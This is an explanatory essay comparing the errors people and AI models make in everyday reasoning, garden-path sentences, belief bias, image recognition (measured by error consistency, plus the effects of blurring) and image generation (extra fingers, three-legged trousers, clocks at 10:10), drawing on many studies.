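People and models had trouble with different coloured-grid puzzles, but their errors are much more alike on short questions about everyday events. Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, wrote 433 such questions for *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* and gave them to 46 language models and 142 people. Each question described a scene in a few sentences with a word or phrase missing, and offered two options to fill the gap. People chose the right option 71 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

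In one question, soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. People and models usually answer correctly that the soup gets warmer. In another, the soup is on the table, so it should get colder, but many people and models still answer "warmer". A detail that doesn't change the right answer can affect responses even more. When there was coffee on the table, 79 percent of people correctly answered "colder", but when there was stew, fewer than 1 percent did.

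People did better when the question was reversed and they had to work backward from the result. If they read that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they could usually work out that the soup had been on the table. They also did slightly better on questions about distant landmarks, such as Milwaukee (64 percent correct), than on those about nearby objects, such as a painting (58 percent). In both cases, if the landmark or object is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali.

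### How close the match is

Studdiford and Lupyan sorted the questions into 22 groups, with two forms of question in each of 11 categories. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, matched people best. Across the groups, how strongly it favoured the right answers correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89.

This figure overstates the match on individual questions, because it comes from the best-matching model and because averages hide many differences. On another set of questions that differed only in irrelevant details, such as coffee or stew, the question-by-question correlation was 0.40. But people also differ from each other. In 15 of the 22 groups, Gemma's answers predicted an individual's answers about as well as the average of the other people's answers did.

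People tended to repeat their errors and gave reasons for their wrong answers, so the errors were not just lapses of attention. In Reason's terms, they look more like mistakes than slips.

The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90 percent of the questions right and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87 percent, compared with 61 percent for Gemma 4 12B. Some of this is unavoidable, since a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time can't share most of the errors of people who are wrong 29 percent of the time. But DeepSeek-R1 tended to write longer reasoning on the questions that people more often got wrong, so some of the same difficulty remained even where it no longer made the errors.

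### Switching off parts of a model

These results fit two accounts. People and models might know a general rule, such as that turning around doesn't move a city, but sometimes fail to apply it, which would be a failure of performance rather than competence. Or they might respond to the whole scene, including details that a rule would ignore, which Studdiford and Lupyan call pattern matching. For example, a painting suggests a room, where people rarely think in compass directions, while a city suggests a map.

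The two accounts are hard to tell apart from answers alone, so the researchers examined the models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. For each question, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and therefore the answer, for instance by putting the painting south of Ali, and three that changed only an irrelevant detail, for instance by replacing the painting with a mountain. They then ran the model on the original question but gave one head the activity it had shown on an altered version. A head was sensitive to content if its activity from the "mountain" version changed the model's preference between the two answers, and sensitive to structure if its activity from the "south" version did.

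Finally, they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, and the model's match with people quickly got worse. Switching off the most structure-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across 15 models. The models did represent abstract relations, but their resemblance to people depended more on the content-sensitive heads.

This is causal evidence, which the correlation alone could not provide. But switching off the content-sensitive heads also lowered accuracy more, and those heads tend to come early in the model, where damage affects all later layers. Some of the lost resemblance may therefore come from general damage. A stricter control would switch off random heads at the same depth. The experiment also can't be repeated on people, so it supports the pattern-matching account much more directly for models than for humans.

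### Sentences that invite a wrong reading

People and models also misread some of the same sentences. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers first take the deer to be what the man hunted. When they reach "ran", they have to revise that reading, because the deer is the subject of a new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence.

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 models on seven difficult structures. The first four in the table are garden-path sentences. The GPT-5 figures are for its low reasoning setting.

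| Example | Question | Intended answer | People correct | GPT-5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? | No | 13% | 32% |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? | No | 19% | 45% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? | No | 30% | 45% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? | No | 42% | 65% |
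| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? | Yes | 28% | 83% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? | The teacher | 32% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? | No | 37% | 100% |

Across all the models, accuracy differed from people's by an average of 17 percentage points on garden-path sentences and 35 on the others. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other structures mainly strain working memory, which models have more of, while garden-path sentences require the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not yet tested this explanation. The test conditions may also have contributed, since people saw each word for less than half a second and couldn't look back, while models had the whole sentence available.

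GPT-5's accuracy on sentences like the one about the deer rose from 32 to about 87 percent at its high reasoning setting.

People's errors on these sentences may also come from what they already know about the world. When they read "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which has no misleading order, only 19 percent gave the intended answer, compared with 13 percent for the garden-path version. The sentence never states what the man hunted, and a deer is a reasonable guess, so most of the "errors" may be inferences from what people know about hunting.

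*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at what comes after the sentence. In a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, a misreading that people had given up still influenced what they wrote next. After reading a garden-path sentence, people completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object in 33.6 percent of cases, compared with 29.1 percent after a version with a comma that prevented the misreading.

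Ding found a similar effect in 24 open models. After a garden-path sentence, they were more likely to treat the next noun as an object, and the increase was about three-quarters as large as after a sentence in which the noun really was an object. Ding traced the effect to the models' internal representation of each word, which they compute from the words before it and never revise. By the time the model reads "ran", it has already stored "the deer" as an object. Replacing the stored representation removed almost all of the effect in two large models.

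Nobody has shown that people store words in this way. Psychologists have suggested that readers keep two competing interpretations in mind, or settle for one that is good enough. People and models may therefore make the same lingering error for different reasons. The word that reveals the misreading also affects them to different degrees. People tend to take longer to read words that a model assigns a lower probability, but *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) reports that this relationship can't account for how much people slow down in garden-path sentences.

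### Plurals of made-up words

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* reports that errors like "sungi", which both people and models made with invented English words, also occurred in other languages. In Catalan, for example, people and models wrote "fronjes" as the plural of "fronja", although the spelling rules require "fronges".

But people and models had trouble in different languages. People did worst in English, with 84.8 percent correct, partly because some English words in the test resembled real words with irregular plurals. Most models did worst in Catalan, which has the fewest speakers of the four languages tested. The number of speakers, a rough proxy for the amount of training text, predicted the models' accuracy better than a measure of grammatical complexity did. Four languages are too few to establish what explains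 the models' accuracy, but the results show that people and models can give the same wrong answers without finding the same languages difficult.

### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have long known that people judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. For example, if all students read, and some people who read also write essays, it doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be other people. Many people accept this argument anyway, but they are much less likely to accept one of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

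Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues found this belief bias in several models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 (*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2022). They wrote new problems, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers, and gave the same problems to people. Both the models and the people were more accurate when the logically correct answer was also believable. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that people took longer to answer.

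The match was weaker on the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a 7 with a D on the back would break it. People often choose the D and the 3, the two cards named in the rule. They do better with a familiar rule, such as one about who is old enough to drink beer.

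Familiar rules helped most of the models too, but their wrong answers differed from people's. They chose the two cards named in the rule less often than people did, and more often chose a card like the F, which can't break the rule. Lampinen and colleagues caution that some of the errors looked more human when they scored the models' answers another way.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, found a larger difference. They gave seven models twelve classic problems, ten times each, and checked whether each wrong answer showed the usual human bias. About a third of GPT-3.5's wrong answers did, and about a fifth of GPT-4's. The models also often changed their answers when given the same problem again. One version of Meta's Llama 2 worked through the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant can keep a door or switch to another.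 It concluded that keeping the door would lose and switching would win, and that the choice therefore made no difference.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi did not test people, and they counted a wrong answer as human-like only if it showed the bias the problem was designed to reveal. People make other errors on these problems too, as Lampinen and colleagues found with the cards, so the difference between people and these models is probably somewhat smaller than it appears from the figures.

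### Newer models

Belief bias has become much weaker in the best models. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and belief agreed and those where they conflicted. Twelve models did better when the two agreed, but for four of these, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the difference was less than 2 percentage points.

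The larger differences in weaker models are harder to interpret. Poddar and colleagues counted arguments made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so most of the problems where logic and belief "agreed" were invalid arguments, and most where they "conflicted" were valid. Their totals imply that a model that rejected every argument would appear to have a bias of about 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest measured bias, at 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16 percent of the valid arguments. Its score may therefore mostly reflect a tendency to answer "incorrect".

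*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing believable and unbelievable conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments. Without reasoning first, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a believable conclusion but only 61 percent of those with an unbelievable one. The believability of the conclusion changed its accuracy by an average of 35 percentage points across valid and invalid arguments. Step-by-step reasoning reduced this effect to about 10 points, and in the newer Qwen3-14B it reduced the effect from 21 points to 1.

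Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause of the bias. They identified one pattern of internal activity that separates arguments a model judges valid from those it judges invalid, and another that separates statements it judges true from those it judges false. The two patterns were similar, and the bias was stronger in models where they were more alike. Adding the pattern for "true" while a model was judging an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid".

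Not all human biases appear in models. If the grass is wet, rain or a sprinkler could be the cause, and learning that it rained should make the sprinkler less likely. People often don't lower the sprinkler's probability enough. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), most models made a larger adjustment than people did. They also mostly avoided another common human error of treating independent causes as if they tended to occur together.

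Classic problems are now a poor test of whether a model shares human biases. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual errors on them, perhaps because they recognise the problems. One well-known problem describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first must be at least as likely, but many people choose the second. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) changed the description to state that Linda was active in the movement, which made the answer obvious. OpenAI's o1 still brought the original puzzle into its response. A person could make this error only if they had already seen the puzzle.

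### Why people and models might share errors

There are three main explanations for the errors that people and models share.

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Both rely on familiar content as they reason | Irrelevant details affect both, even in new questions and even if the model has never read a human reasoning error | Train a model on text without such errors, then give it new questions |
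| Models copy errors from human text | Shared errors follow what people have written and fade when the training text no longer contains them | Run the same training experiment |
| The questions are ambiguous | Clearer wording removes the errors in both | Reword the questions and ask people how they understood them |

Ambiguity probably explains some of the most striking results. Someone who reads about a stew and a stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, while few people would put a cup of coffee on a stove. The question about the man and the deer is ambiguous in a similar way. But ambiguity can't easily explain why people go wrong about the painting, because turning around never changes which way is north. According to Studdiford and Lupyan, the people who got such questions wrong could also recognise their error on reflection. If they had just understood the question differently,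 they would have had no error to recognise.

The ambiguity explanation is also partly compatible with the first one. A reader has to use knowledge of stew, coffee and kitchens to decide what an unclear story means. If people and models interpret such a story the same way, they may share a way of using that knowledge, even if neither has made an error.

In a narrow form of copying, a model repeats wrong answers that it has read. This is unlikely to explain errors on newly written questions, since few people have written down what happens to a stew on a table when someone turns on the stove. On famous puzzles, such copying could even make models look less human, because texts about those puzzles usually explain the right answer. In a broader form, a model reads many human arguments and learns that people accept believable conclusions too easily. Human feedback in post-training could have a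 similar effect. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite a study by Itzhak and colleagues in which post-training strengthened some biases or introduced new ones. But Lampinen and colleagues found no consistent difference in belief bias between models with and without such training.

The broad form is hard to separate from the first explanation because both predict belief bias on new problems. Lampinen and colleagues point out that people and models could both have developed the bias because it usually helps. Most situations people meet are believable, and so is most of the text a model has to predict. A model could therefore learn to favour believable conclusions even from text in which every argument was valid. McCoy and colleagues' work on counting and ciphers makes this plausible, since they predicted from the training task alone that models would favour probable answers.

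Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one model on ordinary text and another on text that described the same world but contained no faulty arguments. If only the first model became biased, copying would be the better explanation, but if both did, the bias would not require human errors. A third model could learn from text in which believable and unbelievable conclusions were equally likely to follow from their premises. If the bias comes from learning that believability is a useful guide to validity, it should be weaker in that model.

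## Recognising pictures

Shared errors are easier to explain in vision than in language, because researchers can control exactly how much of a picture a model receives. They use error consistency to measure how much two observers' errors overlap, adjusting for each observer's accuracy.

### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced the measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Suppose two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ label the same pictures. They agree on a picture if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on this share of the pictures:

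expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, compares this with how often they really agree:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

It is 1 if the observers fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

Two observers who are each 90 percent accurate will agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of the pictures by chance. If they agree on 90 percent, their consistency is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In a set of 100 pictures, each observer then gets ten wrong, and five of those are the same pictures, compared with one expected by chance.

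*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of pictures on which one would have to copy the other's result, right or wrong, while working independently on the rest, to produce their overlap. A κ of 0.44 corresponds to copying on 44 percent of the pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shared errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence of a shared method. For example, two sorting programs can produce the same list every time by different steps. The claim that shared errors are necessary holds better for mistakes than for slips. Two people who recognise objects in the same way but sometimes click the wrong button will do so on different pictures, and if they make no other errors, their consistency will be close to zero.

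### The first comparisons with people

By 2020, image classifiers (networks trained to name the object in a picture) had become as accurate as people on ordinary photographs. In the data that Geirhos and colleagues used, both were right about 96 percent of the time. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair.

Sixteen classifiers also labelled line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a dog with the texture of clocks. On these mixed pictures, people had an average consistency of 0.331 with each other. ResNet-50, a standard classifier, had a consistency of only 0.068 with people, and CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, had a consistency of 0.066 with them. But the two classifiers had a consistency of 0.711 with each other.

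Classifiers with quite different designs also failed on the same pictures. The highest consistency, 0.793, was between a network with 121 layers and one with 18. One reason may be that all the classifiers had learned from the same collection of photographs, ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these classifiers very probably used different strategies. The two groups were equally accurate only on the ordinary photographs. People did better on the altered pictures, identifying 75 percent of silhouettes correctly compared with an average of 54 percent for the classifiers.

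### Recognising pictures with an image generator

Three years later, an image generator set a new record for human-like errors. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested three systems that developers had trained to produce pictures from descriptions. Two of them, Google's Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Such a model can name an object in four steps:

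1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Have the model remove the noise with the help of a caption, such as "A bad photo of a dog".
3. Do the same with a caption for each of the other categories.
4. Choose the category whose caption led to the reconstruction closest to the original picture.

In practice the procedure repeats this with different amounts of noise and adds up the differences. It works because a caption that fits the picture helps the model to restore it. By Bayes' rule,

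P(category | picture) ∝ P(picture | category) × P(category)

and if all the categories are equally likely beforehand, the best one is the one that makes the picture most probable. An ordinary classifier estimates the left side directly. A generator estimates the first factor on the right, and the quality of the reconstruction stands in for it. Google's Parti, the third system, builds pictures from tokens, so it can calculate this probability without reconstructing anything.

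Across 17 sets of altered pictures, Imagen had an average consistency of 0.31 with people, the highest of any model tested. When its label for a mixed picture matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape in 99 percent of cases, compared with 96 percent for people and 21 percent for ResNet-50.

These results attracted interest because of an idea about human vision that the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz put forward in 1867. He argued that the brain infers what could have caused the image on the eye, which requires an internal model of how objects produce images. A generator has something like this model, which an ordinary classifier may lack. If generators made the most human-like errors, people might also use such a model to recognise objects. The generators also handled some illusions as people do. Given the drawing that people can see as a duck or a rabbit, they reconstructed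 a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, depending on the caption.

Jaini and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into this conclusion, because the models differed in size, training data and the resolution of the pictures they received. They also suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model rely on broad outlines more than on fine texture.

### Removing fine detail

Resolution mattered a great deal. The test pictures were 224 by 224 pixels, but Imagen's base model works with pictures of 64 by 64, so Jaini and colleagues had to shrink them to about 8 percent of their original pixel count. Shrinking acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps broad patterns of light and dark and removes fine detail.

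In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) gave the same handicap to a version of OpenCLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption but doesn't generate pictures. Without retraining the model, they either shrank each picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged it again, or blurred it.

| | Consistency with people | Accuracy | Choices by shape |
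|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% | 96% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.26 | 69% | 93% |
| Parti | 0.23 | 58% | 92% |
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 78% | 60% |
| OpenCLIP, shrunk pictures | 0.35 | 75% | 91% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 72% | 96% |

Shrinking the pictures made OpenCLIP's errors more human-like than Imagen's, and blurring them made the gap between OpenCLIP and people half the size of Imagen's. Blurring also made the errors of almost every other model more human-like, though too much blur made them less so.

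Blurring probably works because people don't receive all the detail either. The lens of the eye blurs the image slightly, and the early stages of vision filter it further, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. Wolff and colleagues built a filter from a 1979 study's measurements of human sensitivity to fine and coarse patterns. Consistency rose to 0.365, nearly as high as with the best blur. This is good evidence for their explanation, because nobody had adjusted the filter to fit the errors.

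Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 78 percent to the human level of 72 percent, and two observers can share more errors when they make equally many. This can't easily explain the improvement, because κ could have been as high as 0.84 with the original accuracies but was only 0.28. These are averages, however, and the difference in accuracy may have mattered more for some kinds of picture.

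### Whether the filter explains the generators' advantage

Wolff and colleagues showed that a filter like Imagen's can produce an advantage as large as Imagen's, but this doesn't prove that the filter did so in Imagen itself. Comparing versions of Imagen trained at different resolutions would test this directly.

The other two generators provide some indirect evidence. Stable Diffusion received pictures 512 pixels wide and Parti 256, so neither lost detail through shrinking, yet their errors were no more human-like than those of the unfiltered OpenCLIP. Imagen was the only generator with an advantage, which was small and may not be reliable. When Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for 52 earlier models on the same benchmark, the intervals of neighbouring models in the ranking always overlapped.

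But learning to generate may have some effect of its own. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained networks of the same design on the same pictures, and varied only how much the training rewarded naming objects and modelling the pictures themselves. Error consistency with people was highest for a mixture of the two, and lower for pure classifiers and pure generators. Since all the networks received the same input, shrinking the pictures can't explain the difference. However, networks with more generative training also relied more on shape and less on texture, so they may have learned to ignore fine detail that Imagen never received. Even the best network's errors were less human-like than those of Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

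The filter therefore best explains Imagen's record, and a model can make errors like a person's without generating pictures. This removes most of the support the record seemed to give Helmholtz's idea, though it isn't evidence against the idea.

### When two methods share a filter

Two observers who recognise objects in completely different ways can still make consistent errors simply because both receive blurred pictures. For example, if ten out of 100 pictures are impossible to identify without fine detail, both observers get those ten wrong. If each also gets five of the other 90 wrong, independently, both are 85 percent accurate, and they can be expected to agree on about 90.6 pictures, compared with 74.5 by chance. Their consistency is then 0.161/0.255, or 0.63, well above the human average of 0.43.

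Two observers are likely to make the same errors if they recognise objects in the same way, but also if they both lack the same information. Shared errors are therefore strong evidence against complete independence, but only weak evidence about which explanation is right. To find out, researchers have to give both observers the same limits and see how much resemblance remains. Blurring the pictures does this, which makes the comparison more "species-fair", in Firestone's terms.

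A filter that makes errors look misleadingly similar when it affects both observers can also make them look misleadingly different when it affects only one. This may explain some of the difference found in 2020. The classifiers received sharp pictures, while people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and were limited by their eyesight, so their errors may have differed partly because of what reached them and not because of how they recognised objects.

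### Limits of the measure

Error consistency (κ) becomes hard to interpret when accuracy is very high. If one observer is perfect, κ is zero however the other performs, and if both are perfect, it is undefined because there are no errors to compare. High accuracy limits κ even when neither observer is perfect. If people get 72 percent of the pictures right and a model gets 98 percent right, κ can't exceed 0.10, even if people also fail on every picture the model gets wrong. A very accurate model will therefore always look unlike people on this measure, whichever errors it makes.

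Making the task easier for people by showing each picture for longer doesn't solve this. They would make fewer errors, and Wolff and colleagues expect that a larger share of them would be random lapses of attention or slips of the hand.

Small samples also make estimates of κ imprecise. With 400 pictures, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and models in earlier work. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of around 75 percent. When they reanalysed the earlier results, the gap between people and models held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

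The measure also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a cat a dog and a model calls it an oven, κ counts this as agreement because both were wrong. This discards much of the useful information in an error. With 16 categories there are 15 ways to be wrong, so two observers giving the same wrong answer can be much stronger evidence of a common cause than both being wrong, as it was with the copied misprints in citations. The evidence is weaker when almost anyone might make the same mistake, such as calling a blurry cat a dog.

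*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) illustrates how a count of right and wrong answers can hide differences in the kinds of error models make. A diffusion model identified 77.6 percent of single objects correctly, compared with 95.8 percent for an ordinary classifier. But when a picture contained two objects, the diffusion model was less likely than the ordinary classifier to give one object the colour of the other.

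### Newer models

The best models no longer have trouble with many of the altered pictures, partly because their training data from the web already includes blurred and grainy ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore designed six stranger distortions. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They tested 58 models and 19 people, who gave 11,400 answers in total.

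The best models generally matched or beat the best person, but their errors still differed from people's. Error consistency between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (elsewhere in the paper the range is 0 to 0.4), similar to the range for older models. Li and colleagues concluded that models had become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

That conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. Only one person saw each picture, so agreement between people wasn't measured and might itself be close to 0.45. Differences in accuracy also limit how high κ can go. Some of the models' correct answers are better evidence that they work differently from people. At the highest setting, stickers covered about 92 percent of the object, yet some models still named it, probably from scraps of background. People did much worse on these pictures.

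The latest models come closer to people on at least one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than people, who averaged 72 percent. Four of those were also at least as consistent with people as two people were with each other on average (0.489). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first, and the highest scores were between 0.54 and 0.59. The other 30 had a median of about 0.38.

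These scores are uncertain because they come from only 80 pictures. Silhouettes may also make the errors of people and models more alike, because they remove texture and inner detail and leave both with only the outline. Consistency between pairs of people on the silhouettes varied widely, from 0.15 to 0.81, so some people's errors resembled each other's less than the best models' errors resembled those of the group.

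## Drawing pictures

Almost everyone can recognise a bicycle, but many people can't draw one that would work. In Lawson's *The science of cycology* (2006), adults often made serious mistakes about how the parts fit together. Some thought the chain went around the front wheel as well as the back one, which would make the bicycle very hard to steer. Bicycle experts and people who could look at a real bicycle during the test made fewer such errors, but neither group avoided them entirely. Lawson cites the psychologist Kevin O'Regan's idea that people use the world as an "outside memory". They don't need to remember where the chain goes because they can usually look.

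Young children also tend to draw what they know instead of what they see. In a 1972 experiment by Freeman and Janikoun, children drew a cup whose handle was out of sight, and the younger ones usually drew the handle anyway.

Untrained adults have more trouble with surfaces, light and proportion. They tend to draw outlines with little shading and to put the eyes too high on the head. But they rarely give a hand six fingers, because they draw the fingers one at a time and know when to stop. Young children are less reliable. Florence Goodenough's Draw-a-Man test of 1926, which used drawings to estimate children's mental development, gave a point for the right number of fingers, which was useful only because some children got the number wrong.

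Image generators long had almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They produced convincing skin, cloth and evening light, but also hands with six fingers. People make structural errors too, such as drawing a bicycle that can't steer. But someone who misdraws the chain has a false belief about bicycles, so the error is a mistake in Reason's sense, and the sixth finger needs a different explanation.

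### Five kinds of fault

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) sorts the visible faults of generated pictures into five categories. The researchers made pictures with 2024 versions of Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and asked people to tell them from real photographs. They then annotated the 218 generated pictures that people identified correctly less than 80 percent of the time. The last column of the table shows how often people mentioned each category in their comments on the experiment, which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 labelled.

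| Category | Example | Share of pictures | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | A hand with extra or missing fingers | 51% | 61% |
| Style | Waxy skin, or light like a film still | 39% | 30% |
| Function | A guitar with slack strings | 59% | 21% |
| Physics | Shadows that fall in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Cultural fit | Swimsuits at a funeral | 6% | 4% |

Faults of function were the most common, but people mentioned anatomy about three times as often. Lawson's bicycles suggest that this is partly because someone who doesn't know where a chain goes won't notice one in the wrong place. Functional faults also tend to appear away from the main subject. Increasing viewing time from one second to unlimited helped most with these faults, raising accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 11 points each for anatomy and style.

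In the main part of the experiment, people correctly identified 76 percent of generated pictures and 74 percent of photographs. They mistook the other 26 percent of photographs for generated pictures, so they were about 2.9 times as likely to call a picture "generated" when it was. But the researchers had picked their 450 generated pictures from more than 3,000. When they generated new ones from some of the same prompts without selecting them, the selected pictures looked more real than 84 percent of the new ones. A picture's lack of flaws can therefore be due as much to human selection as to the generator.

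### Filling the gap between kinds of picture

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) investigated why diffusion models draw extra fingers by studying small models whose training pictures they knew completely. One training set, Simple Shapes, had black-and-white pictures divided into three columns. A triangle could appear in the first column, a square in the second and a pentagon in the third, each with a probability of one half. No training picture contained two shapes of the same kind, but about 5 percent of the pictures the model generated did.

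The explanation is easier to follow with numbers than with pictures. Suppose that every training example is either 1 or 2, equally often, and that a model has to recover the original from a value x, which includes noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate is

estimate = 1 + 1 / (1 + e^(−100(x − 1.5)))

For x = 1.45 this gives 1.01, and for x = 1.55 it gives 1.99, so the estimate should jump from almost 1 to almost 2 over a very small range of x. Neural networks tend to learn a gentler slope. If a network's estimate for 1.45 is 1.3, the denoising step will pull the value towards 1.3, which never occurs in the training data, and later steps may leave the value in the gap between 1 and 2.

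Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, where a mode is a cluster of similar training examples. They trained a model on numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3 and generated 100 million new ones, some of which fell in the gaps between clusters. Fewer landed there when the model had more training data or took more denoising steps, or when the clusters were further apart. When the researchers replaced the network's estimates with the exact values, no numbers fell in the gaps. This is good evidence that inexact estimates cause the error, because nothing else had changed.

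With Simple Shapes, the researchers found that pictures with a square near the top occupied one region of the network's internal representation, and those with a square near the bottom occupied another. In the gap between these regions, they found generated pictures with two complete squares, one near the top and one near the bottom. A pixel-by-pixel average of a picture from each region would instead show two faint squares.

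They then trained a model from scratch on 5,000 photographs of hands, taken of 190 people opening and closing their fingers in front of a white background. The model drew some hands with six to eight fingers, even though the hands in the photographs were large and fully visible. A common explanation of extra fingers, that hands in ordinary photographs are small or half hidden, therefore does not apply here. Fingers can take many positions, so a picture between two poses might include fingers from both, like the two squares. This is only an analogy, because the researchers did not trace the extra fingers through the network as they had the squares.

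There was also some sign of uncertainty while the pictures were being generated. At each step, a diffusion model's estimate of the noise implies an estimate of the finished picture, and this estimate varied more from step to step for the impossible pictures. The variation can't be seen in the finished picture. A threshold on it caught 80 percent of the faulty hands and wrongly flagged 19 percent of the good ones.

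### Three-legged trousers

If a diffusion model learned its training task perfectly, it would only reproduce its training pictures, so the second explanation is that new pictures come from some failure to learn the task. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this failure in one type of network to two limits. The network adjusts each pixel using only a small area around it, and it treats similar areas in much the same way wherever they are in the picture. From these limits they derived a formula that needs no trained network and turns noise into pictures by combining patches of different training pictures.

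Given the same starting noise, the formula and the trained networks produced very similar pictures. On small pictures of clothing, they made the same errors, including trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Late in the process, each pixel depended directly only on an area around it less than about five pixels wide, so whether one part of the picture became a leg could not depend directly on how many legs there were elsewhere.

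The theory correctly predicts which trousers will have three legs. That success is much stronger evidence for it than predicting only that some will, which many theories could do. The theory also implies that the errors and the originality have the same source, since a third leg is a new combination of familiar patches.

The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If the problem is an overly smooth estimate, more training data and more denoising steps should help. If the problem is the small area, the network needs a way to connect distant parts of a picture. Most current generators do this with a mechanism called attention. The formula matched a model with attention less closely, explaining a median of 77 percent of the variation in its pictures, compared with about 90 percent or more for models without attention. The small area may therefore explain the errors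 of large commercial generators less well than it explains the three-legged trousers.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Generated clocks tend to show 10:10, which neither explanation accounts for. Watch advertisements have used this time for decades, so it is probably overrepresented in training pictures. *It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 image models in October 2026 with prompts for three clocks in a row. When the prompt did not mention a time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67 percent of the pictures.

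Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Only 34 percent of the pictures had all three clocks right. Of the wrong clocks, 44 percent showed 10:10. If the hands had pointed in random directions, only about 1 percent would have met his definition of 10:10. The form of the error is therefore strong evidence that a learned default is involved, though his study did not examine the training pictures. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that 48 percent of Flux.2's readable clocks were near 10:10, although the prompts asked for various times.

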